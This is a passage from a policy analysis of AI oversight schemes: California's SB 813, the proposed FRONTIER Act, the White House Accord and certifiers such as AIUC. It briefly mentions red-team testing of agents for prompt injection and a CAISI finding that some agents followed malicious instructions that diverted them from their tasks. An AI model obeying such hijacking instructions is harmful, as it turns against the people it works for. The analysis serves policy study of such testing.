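|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
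| May 2025 | Attorney General | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overturn |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing |
| July 2026, with committee amendments | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

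The March 2025 version of the bill gave broader protection than Ball's plan. It protected everyone involved unless they had caused the harm on purpose. Ball's safe harbour covered only misuse by other people, and it would not protect a developer who was reckless or grossly negligent.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing, gives an example of how the bill could block lawsuits. A company buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that firms would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, because knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional.

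In its analysis, the committee also anticipated a race to the bottom among verifiers. The only penalty verifiers faced for any misconduct was losing their designation, and the committee doubted that the Attorney General had the capacity to oversee them.

The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a much weaker protection, a presumption in the developer's favour that a victim could overcome with contrary evidence the court accepted. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none, but it did not pass that year. In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to *Bill spotlight* (2025). The January 2026 version had no legal protection. Amendments in July 2026 added the clause about relevant evidence.

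That clause is close to how the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group that opposed the bill, described existing law in 2025. The group argued that a company could already tell a court that it had met a verifier's standards, and that the court could decide how much this proved. The final law therefore probably changes little for a developer in court.

This matters for niches because Ball's scheme depends on firms wanting the safe harbour. Suppose an agent startup expects lawsuits to cost it $2 million a year, and a certificate costs $500,000. Under the March 2025 version, certification would have removed nearly all of that expected cost. Under the signed law, an audit must cut the startup's expected lawsuit costs by a quarter to pay for itself, and the startup cannot know how much weight a court will give the audit. Some customers, such as banks, may insist on an audit anyway.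 A university laboratory that gives away a biological model has no such customers, so a specialist overseer for biological models would find very little demand in California.

### The clause about market segments

The 2025 versions of SB 813 came closer to Ball's niches than any other text discussed here. They required the Attorney General to consider whether an applicant served a particular part of the AI industry, "existing or potential", and allowed applicants to submit a plan "tailored to a particular artificial intelligence market segment".

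The Judiciary Committee noted that the bill did not limit such a body to certifying products in its own segment. An organisation approved on the basis of a plan for warehouse robots could then have certified biological models. Because its certificates would have carried protection from lawsuits, this would have encouraged regulatory arbitrage. The clause was still in the version that the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysed in May, after the safe harbour had been narrowed. The signed law has no equivalent clause.

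By June 2026, the bill instead dealt with the variety of AI systems through standards written by a state commission. The commission would have written two levels of standards, a minimum based on existing law and an advanced one based on emerging good practice. Each published standard would have named the "category, use case, or type" of AI it applied to. The commission could have written one standard for open-weight models and another for finished agents, and any qualified auditor could have applied both.

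The final law drops the commission and these labels. California considered separate bodies for different segments, then separate standards, and enacted neither. The agency could still adopt separate standards, because the law lets it revise its criteria and consult experts, but it is not required to.

### Trade associations and Fathom

Technology and business groups opposed SB 813 throughout, but their arguments changed as the bill did. In 2025, the trade association TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and complained that industry would have too little say. By January 2026, after the bill had lost its safe harbour, TechNet was arguing that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). This criticism is fair, because the scheme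 is voluntary and offers no legal protection.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that AI is a general-purpose technology used in highly specialised industries, and that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for all of them. Standards organisations instead bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees.

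This is a good argument against having a small group of generalists write every standard, but it is not an argument for separate oversight bodies. ISO is a single organisation with many specialist committees, one of which wrote its standard for factory robots. The Assembly committee suggested a similar arrangement for California, with working groups drafting individual standards for the commission to approve.

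TechNet also warned of a patchwork of state schemes. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut had its pilot, so a developer could face several incompatible definitions of good practice. The risk is small while the schemes are voluntary, because a developer can ignore the ones it dislikes. It would grow if insurers or customers began to demand certificates, and grow further if each state had a different verifier for each segment.

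Fathom sponsored SB 813 and told the Senate committee in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as verifiers, so it had an interest in the outcome. It mainly answered critics by arguing that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, whereas IVOs can adjust their oversight as the technology and its risks change. It cited as precedents the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the LEED certificates for environmentally friendly buildings, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards.

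These precedents are better support for private or voluntary standards than for competing overseers. The FASB writes one set of accounting standards, which many competing auditors apply. NIST, a government agency, publishes frameworks but doesn't certify anyone. Neither has a rival with easier standards that a company could choose instead.

The final law meets several of the trade associations' demands. It requires the agency to align its procedures with existing audit standards where practical and to accept equivalent audits done for other purposes. It also requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. The law may no longer do what Fathom wanted, because developers now have little legal reason to take part.

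### A compulsory federal scheme

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He had released a broader draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June. The bill is not law, and Congress has been slow with AI bills generally. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

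The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, places developers in three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
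| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

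The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own plan, while the IVO judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. A developer that follows a weak plan could therefore pass the audit and fail the IVO's assessment.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. In the June draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing centre, would have done so, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. As in California, applicants would propose their own methods. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only if every part of its plan was adequate.

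An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For an open-weight model, it would presumably have to count the benefits of open release, which a general overseer might neglect. The bill includes no method for comparing such benefits with a small chance of many deaths.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits, whereas Ball's proposal would protect developers. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt an IVO, and few organisations might apply for a licence. But the immunity removes a reason for IVOs to be careful, which leaves the licence as the main safeguard.

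The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule resembles the Vigilant Incentives in Bova's model, where an overseer loses its income if it misses unsafe behaviour. The rule could also lead IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, which would make it harder for developers to see which ones matter.

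Revoking an IVO's licence would harm its other clients less than under Ball's plan, because they would have no safe harbour to lose. They would still need a new IVO, and there might not be many. If six developers were in the top tier and two IVOs shared them equally, each developer would provide a third of its IVO's income, more than twice the share that the OTS received from Washington Mutual. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of IVOs, their independence and the obstacles to entering the market.

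### A general overseer that hires specialists

Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would assess a whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but could subcontract parts of the work to organisations with specialised expertise. The Act has no separate IVOs for open-weight models, agents, biology or robots.

An IVO assessing OpenAI, for example, could examine the company's management and security with its own staff. It could hire a biosecurity laboratory to test whether the models help people make biological weapons, and another firm to test the models' hacking abilities. The IVO would have to sign the final report and would remain responsible for all of it. If one subcontractor found a dangerous ability and another found a weakness in the monitoring of agents, the IVO could see that the two together posed a greater risk than either alone.

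This would avoid the main problems with niches, such as finding enough clients for each specialist and deciding who oversees a product that falls into two segments.

The Under Secretary would also set up procedures for panels of outside experts on "one or more specific catastrophic risks", which would advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons, for example, could warn that an applicant's proposed tests were too weak. These panels would divide expertise by type of harm, like the licensed red-teaming companies in Hadfield and Clark's example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar division in June 2026, when he called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research.

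The main weakness is that the IVO would choose its own subcontractors. A developer can look for a lenient IVO, and an IVO that wants to keep its clients can look for a lenient laboratory. The bill limits this by applying the rules on conflicts of interest and staff qualifications to subcontractors, and by requiring applicants to name their proposed subcontractors. A licensing authority could also approve a list of laboratories for each type of test, or assign laboratories to IVOs at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

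Another problem is that the bill grants immunity to a licensed IVO but does not clearly extend it to subcontractors. Under the bill, a subcontractor stands "in the place of" the IVO, but that phrase appears in a passage about obligations. A biosecurity laboratory might refuse the most sensitive work if it could be sued over a disaster while the IVO that hired it could not.

Specialist subcontractors can also contribute to accidents, as in the break-ins from Irregular's test environments. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would be responsible for such a firm's work, so it would have good reason to check that a test environment is sealed before anyone uses it.

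### Four invented firms

Under this bill, most companies in Ball's four segments would never deal with a licensed IVO. The table applies the bill's definitions to four invented firms, with revenue and AI spending totaled over three years.

| Firm | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $3 billion | Large frontier developer: yearly audit, but no IVO |
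| Agent startup that retrains the open-weight developer's model | 10^24 for the retraining | $30 million | $40 million | Unclear: lowest tier or outside |
| Biology company with a DNA model | 5 × 10^24 | $20 million | $300 million | Outside |
| Robot maker with its own control model | 3 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $12 billion | Outside |

The open-weight developer has to publish a plan and have it audited. It would need an IVO only if its revenue rose above $5 billion and its spending reached $10 billion. The revenue test particularly favours open-weight developers, because a company that gives its models away may spend a great deal and earn little. A developer that spent $10 billion and earned $40 million would be in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed test is based on spending alone, so it would not have this gap.

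The bill contains a useful rule for open-weight models. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that had first offered the model over the internet would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights.

**The agent startup** is a harder case. The bill counts both original and later training toward a model's compute, so the retrained model passes 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is someone who "has trained" such a model, and the startup did only 0.5% of the work. If a court decided that this was enough, the startup would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. If not, it would have no obligations. No independent party would have to test the finished agent in either case.

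Even under an emergency order, the startup could probably carry on if it had downloaded the weights and worked alone. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally cover modified versions of it. The order would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs, a category that New York's legislators dropped from their own law. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them.

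**The biology company** falls outside the bill for two reasons. Its model used too little compute, and the bill's definition of a foundation model, like California's, does not cover a model trained only on DNA, so using more compute would not bring the company under the bill. The Under Secretary also could not lower the compute threshold to include it, because the bill allows only increases.

**The robot maker** passes both financial tests for the top tier, but those tests apply only to frontier developers, and its model used less than a third of the compute needed to qualify as one. If it rented a model from OpenAI or Google, an IVO might assess the supplier. Nobody would assess the robot under this bill, but existing machinery and product safety law would still apply.

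All four firms could volunteer for an assessment in California once the state had designated IVOs. Ball thought firms like the startup and the biology company might want an overseer of their own, but neither law gives them much reason to hire one.

### What the states could no longer do

The FRONTIER Act could also prevent states from filling these gaps, because it would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

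The wording is broader than that aim. The headings refer to "frontier AI", but the text beneath them refers to "an AI model" and defines a developer as anyone who builds one. A state could therefore be unable to require audits of the biology company, even though the federal law does not cover the company. A court might read the clause more narrowly because of its headings. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the ban to developers that the federal law covers.

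SB 813 would probably survive because it does not require developers to do anything. States could also keep regulating companies that use AI systems, as long as the rules put no duties on the developers.

### The White House Accord

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

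The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may lack the skills the standards require, and a company will have some influence over how its auditor interprets the standards.

Like the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, the Accord divides the market by company, not by product. Its signatories include developers of open-weight models and of agents, so one auditor could audit both. It does not cover a small agent startup, a university that publishes a biological model or a robot maker that has not signed. If the Accord lasts and its auditors publish enough of their findings, it could provide the first practical evidence of how well a general auditor handles a company with several kinds of product.

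### The risk of checking the wrong things

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, supports outside assessment in principle but doubts that current proposals will do it well. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warned that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have defined those tools too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much.

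That law covers one kind of product and requires one kind of audit, and other specialised oversight schemes could have the same trouble. For example, startups might avoid a body for "agents built on heavily modified models" by showing that their modifications were light. A general law can also be too narrow. The FRONTIER Act concerns only catastrophic risks, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53. An IVO could meet all the bill's requirements without considering whether an office agent deletes customers' files or a robot injures its owner.

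A second CDT article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that designing tests that measure what assessors want to know is still very difficult. Fathom's answer, that IVOs can change their methods faster than legislators can change a law, is most persuasive on this point, but faster revision helps only if somebody can tell which tests work. California leaves that judgement to a state agency that has yet to write its criteria. The FRONTIER Act gives it to an Under Secretary advised by specialists, which seems the better arrangement for risks as technical as biological weapons.

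## Specialised AI oversight bodies already at work

California has until 2028 to decide how an organisation becomes an IVO, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Private specialists have already started work without a licence. Their work is a first test of Ball's suggestion that new oversight bodies could find their own niches. He looks largely right about agents, since a startup sells a certificate designed for them and well-known companies are buying it. Biology also has specialised bodies, though they depend on donors. It is hard to point to any for open-weight models.

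### A certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, launched a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. The company's founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI safety organisations, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it raised a further $40 million in September 2026.

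The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. According to *AIUC-1 Certification Services* by Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, a company that wants a certificate goes through roughly these steps.

1. The company and its auditor agree which product the certificate will cover.
2. The auditor collects evidence about the company's policies, legal arrangements and technical safeguards.
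3. Testers attack the agent, for example with prompt injection, and check whether it invents answers or misuses its tools.
4. The company fixes the weaknesses they find.
5. The auditor sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

This takes about four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer service agent and holds the certificate itself. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months, four times as often as Ball's yearly audits. A developer that updated its agent every week could still release about a dozen versions between tests.

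At least seven companies hold an AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its own agent had passed after more than 900 tests, and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Bramwell (2026) reported in November that BlackLine, a financial software company, had also been certified.

Several of these companies sell agents to businesses and rely at least partly on other firms' models, so they are close to the segment Ball described. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found evidence of outside testing only for agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. AIUC-1 has since brought outside testing to smaller companies, which is the best evidence so far that a specialist can reach firms that general oversight misses.

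AIUC's certificate has probably not reached the smallest companies. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, thinks it is realistic mainly for large businesses, because audits and quarterly tests are a serious commitment. AIUC does not publish a list price.

### An overseer that also arranges insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about several earlier certificates, compares this arrangement with the credit rating agencies in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He points out that AIUC gave itself the authority to accredit auditors. The auditors of its best-known counterparts answer to an outside body.

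The companies also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business and so have an incentive to be lenient. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive. Zeltser says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, an older certificate for data security. He also says that AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which would mean a lenient auditor could go easy only on the paperwork. But Mindgard says the auditor runs them, in which case a lenient auditor could weaken the tests too.

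AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This resembles Bova's Vigilant Incentives. But Mindgard reports that AIUC, which is not a licensed insurer, designs and prices the policies, while a licensed partner pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the claims.

Invented figures show how much this weakens the incentive. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for its policy, and AIUC receives $30,000 of this plus a $20,000 bonus if there are no claims. If the agent causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays it and AIUC loses the $20,000 bonus. AIUC could also lose the insurer's trust, and with it the whole business, which is probably the stronger reason to test carefully. But the insurer would first have to notice a pattern in the claims, and a new product has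 few claims to look at.

The certificate's scope is also loose because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The company decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. It could get an agent with few permissions certified and sell a less restricted one under a similar name. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, data and model versions the audit covered. A bank's security team can do that, but an outsider whom the agent might harm usually cannot, because the detailed report goes to the company that paid for it.

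Outsiders also cannot tell how strict the standard is. Companies fix problems before the final audit, which is good for safety, but it means outsiders can infer little from the number of certificates about how many agents were dangerous at first. According to Mindgard, AIUC has no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not how many its agent failed, and neither Fin nor Sensiba offers evidence that certified agents cause less harm than others.

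### Public and industry bodies for agents

Two governments have also produced work on agents, each through an existing general body. CAISI, the federal AI testing centre within NIST, launched a programme for agents in early 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into security and agents' identities. The identity research could help with Hadfield's proposed register, which needs a reliable way to link an agent to the business responsible for it.

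CAISI does not certify agents under this programme and cannot punish a company that ignores its guidelines. The guidelines may still matter, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, before the standards begin to influence what buyers require and how supervisors act.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access, keep named people accountable for it, test it, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, so companies that don't follow it face no penalty under it, though other laws still apply. Its advice covers much the same layers that failed in the 2026 break-ins. Singapore wrote the framework without creating a separate agency for AI agents.

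The Agentic AI Foundation is an industry body funded by its member companies. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open software projects, set it up in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new body looks after shared technology such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, but it does not certify that agents are safe.

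A protocol can nonetheless change behaviour without an inspector, because software that departs from it may fail to connect. If the foundation built a strong identity check into the protocol, developers would have a practical reason to adopt that check. For now, AIUC-1 includes security controls for these connections, so one specialist body checks how companies use technology that another maintains.

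### Biosecurity bodies that depend on donors

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works on DNA synthesis screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative developed the idea, and IBBIS became an independent organisation in Geneva in 2024. Philanthropic donors provide most of its money. It offers DNA suppliers free, open-source screening software. A supplier that uses the software still decides whether to fill an order, and IBBIS cannot penalise one that ignores a warning.

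IBBIS has the modest power to control access to sensitive data from Wittmann and colleagues' study of AI-altered proteins, because publishing all the data might have helped someone evade screening. Researchers can request the sensitive data if they have a legitimate reason, and IBBIS refuses those who don't. Few other bodies described here can turn someone away with any practical effect.

NTI, which Ted Turner and Sam Nunn founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear dangers, would like developers to similarly control who can use the riskiest biological models. Its managed-access framework is voluntary, and developers that adopt it decide whom to admit. Donors again fund the work. Few developers restrict access to their biological models so far, and some of those may do so for commercial reasons.

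Neither body certifies biological foundation models or depends on fees from their developers. That fits the earlier doubt about whether university groups would pay for a certificate. Not relying on fees also spares both organisations the pressure to please paying clients, but donors can lose interest, and users of a free service have no contractual right to complain if it works badly.

### Open-weight models

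It is unclear whether any organisation sets or checks safety standards specifically for open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative defines what counts as open-source AI, which concerns licences and disclosure. ROOST, a nonprofit backed by technology companies and foundations, provides free safety tools that companies can choose to run. Neither of these prominent bodies decides whether a model is safe to release. Concordia AI and Z.AI have written a risk framework for open-weight models, but a written framework does not provide staff to enforce it.

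General bodies have done some of the testing. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. CAISI, a single general body, tested open-weight models as agents and compared them with closed ones, work that would have required at least two of Ball's niche bodies. It could publish the results, but it had no power to make DeepSeek change anything.

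Funding may help explain why open-weight models have no obvious specialist overseer. A bank that buys an agent can ask the seller for a certificate and choose another seller if there is none. Someone who downloads a free model usually pays the developer nothing and signs no contract, so they have less leverage to demand one. If the bank builds an agent on that model, an AIUC-1 audit would examine the agent but leave the model that others download unchanged.

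Hosting sites could create the missing demand for outside testing. If Hugging Face refused to list the most capable models until an outside tester had tested a modified version, developers would need to find a tester. Hugging Face would lose some models to less demanding sites.

### A generalist for comparison

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on audits of whole frontier AI companies. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. It is a nonprofit that relies on donations. Its early supporters included Fathom and AIUC, so this generalist body has received money from a specialist one.

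AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at the highest level would have to convince even rival governments. The scale applies to a company's safety and security practices as a whole, which is close to the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. AVERI would not sanction a developer that fell short. It set out to design and promote audits and does not perform them as a business.

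AIUC has certified agents but has published little about how they performed. AVERI has published a method for examining companies, but it has no record of certified companies and so cannot provide the comparison needed to decide between specialised and uniform oversight.

### What these bodies can and cannot do

| Body or programme | Main source of money | Who takes part | What it does | If a firm falls short |
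|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Investors, fees and insurance commission | At least seven certified companies | Tests and certifies agents | No certificate, and possibly no insurance |
| CAISI's agent programme | US taxpayers | Companies and researchers that choose to comment | Writes voluntary guidelines and does research | No penalty |
| Singapore's agent framework | Singapore's taxpayers | Companies that choose to follow it | Gives advice on using agents | No penalty under the framework |
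| Agentic AI Foundation | Member companies | AI developers and other technology firms | Maintains shared protocols | Software may not connect |
| IBBIS | Donors | DNA suppliers and researchers | Offers screening software and manages access to sensitive data | Can refuse access to data, but not stop a DNA order |
| NTI's managed-access work | Donors | Developers that choose to adopt it | Proposes rules for access to biological models | The developer decides |
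| AVERI | Donors | No certified companies | Designs audits of frontier developers | No penalty |

None of these bodies can fine a company, order it to withdraw a product, or force it to hand over a model for testing. AIUC comes closest to having a penalty, but a company can avoid it by never applying. The EU's AI Office already has all of these powers over general-purpose models, and they are the clearest difference between a public regulator and the specialist bodies.

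A licence would give these bodies only some of what they lack. Under California's law, AIUC could become an IVO but would still have no power over a company that did not hire it. The FRONTIER Act would compel only the very largest developers to use an IVO, and most of AIUC's known clients are much smaller.

### How buyers shape what specialists check

AI agents have the most developed specialist oversight body, mainly because of corporate buyers. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1 certification is that customers are asking for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, considers it a good fit for companies in healthcare, finance, defence and insurance, where a customer may have to justify its use of AI to a regulator.

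Insurance adds to the demand. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, so a company that uses an agent may have to look for separate cover. In a report described in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, AIUC expects disputes over which policy should pay when an agent causes harm. The user may blame the developer, who may reply that the user gave the agent too much access. AIUC benefits if companies worry about this, but the Manus example showed that the uncertainty is real.

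AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that an agent that passes the audit could get better insurance terms, much as a car with airbags does. Neely's stronger claim, that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one", doesn't seem to describe the market so far. Companies were using most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index without any documented outside test, and nothing suggests that they all had special insurance.

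Specialists that depend on buyers will tend to test for what buyers fear. KPMG lists tests for invented answers, unsuitable content and prompt injection, all of which could embarrass the company that uses the agent or cost it money. But the victims of the worst incidents in 2026 were outsiders, and no customer of OpenAI had an obvious reason to pay for tests that would protect an Australian government website.

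Liability insurance narrows this gap, because an insurer that has to compensate outsiders will want to know whether the agent might harm them. AIUC-1 also covers actions beyond an agent's intended scope. But the incentive extends only to harm the company might have to pay for. Ball's safe harbour would reduce what the company might have to pay when a customer misused the agent, so it could weaken the demand for insurance that has helped to create the specialist most useful to his scheme.

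Checks on biological risks can be weak when buyers do not demand strict ones. AIUC-1's "society" area includes safeguards against misuse of agents for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of its requirements. A company buying a customer service agent has little reason to insist on more, and a serious test would need a biosecurity laboratory. Donors and governments will probably have to keep paying for this testing.

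### Overlapping certificates

Agent companies already hold several certificates. KPMG was certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, before it obtained AIUC-1. Many software suppliers also have a SOC 2 report. Zeltser recommends that buyers check for both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, because ISO 42001 covers the company's management and AIUC-1 covers the agent.

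| Certificate or report | What it examines |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 | How a supplier protects data and runs its services |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI |
| AIUC-1 | How a particular agent behaves, and the safeguards around it |

The paperwork for the three overlaps because each covers matters such as responsibility for risks and access to data. Vanta, which sells compliance software, estimates in *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* that the initial ISO audit typically costs $7,000 to $20,000. That is a small expense for KPMG but could matter to a startup with five employees, which would also have to spend staff time on the audit.

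Fees at this level could also make it hard for a niche overseer to cover its costs. At $20,000 per client, the specialist overseer in the earlier example would need 100 clients to break even instead of four. Technical testing should cost more than a management review, but buyers used to ISO fees may resist paying the $500,000 assumed in that example.

Private bodies have started to combine these checks. In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, announced a joint assurance product for AI agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining the two existing schemes. With a single engagement, a company could avoid giving the same evidence to two auditors.

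Auditors were already working across the schemes. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, Sensiba offers AIUC-1, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 audits, and BSI, a British certification company with a very broad business, includes AIUC-1 in its range. Many of the people who apply this specialised standard therefore work for general auditing firms. The leading specialist for agents had partnered with the accountants' professional body about 15 months after its own public launch.

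All this overlap is within one of Ball's segments. There is much less evidence about firms that sell into several segments, partly because only agents have a specialised certificate with a real market. A company that put a certified agent in control of a factory robot would still need to meet the machinery standards, since neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1 covers whether a robot arm stops before it hits someone. The company could reuse some records of software updates and security, but would have to test the agent again with the robot attached.
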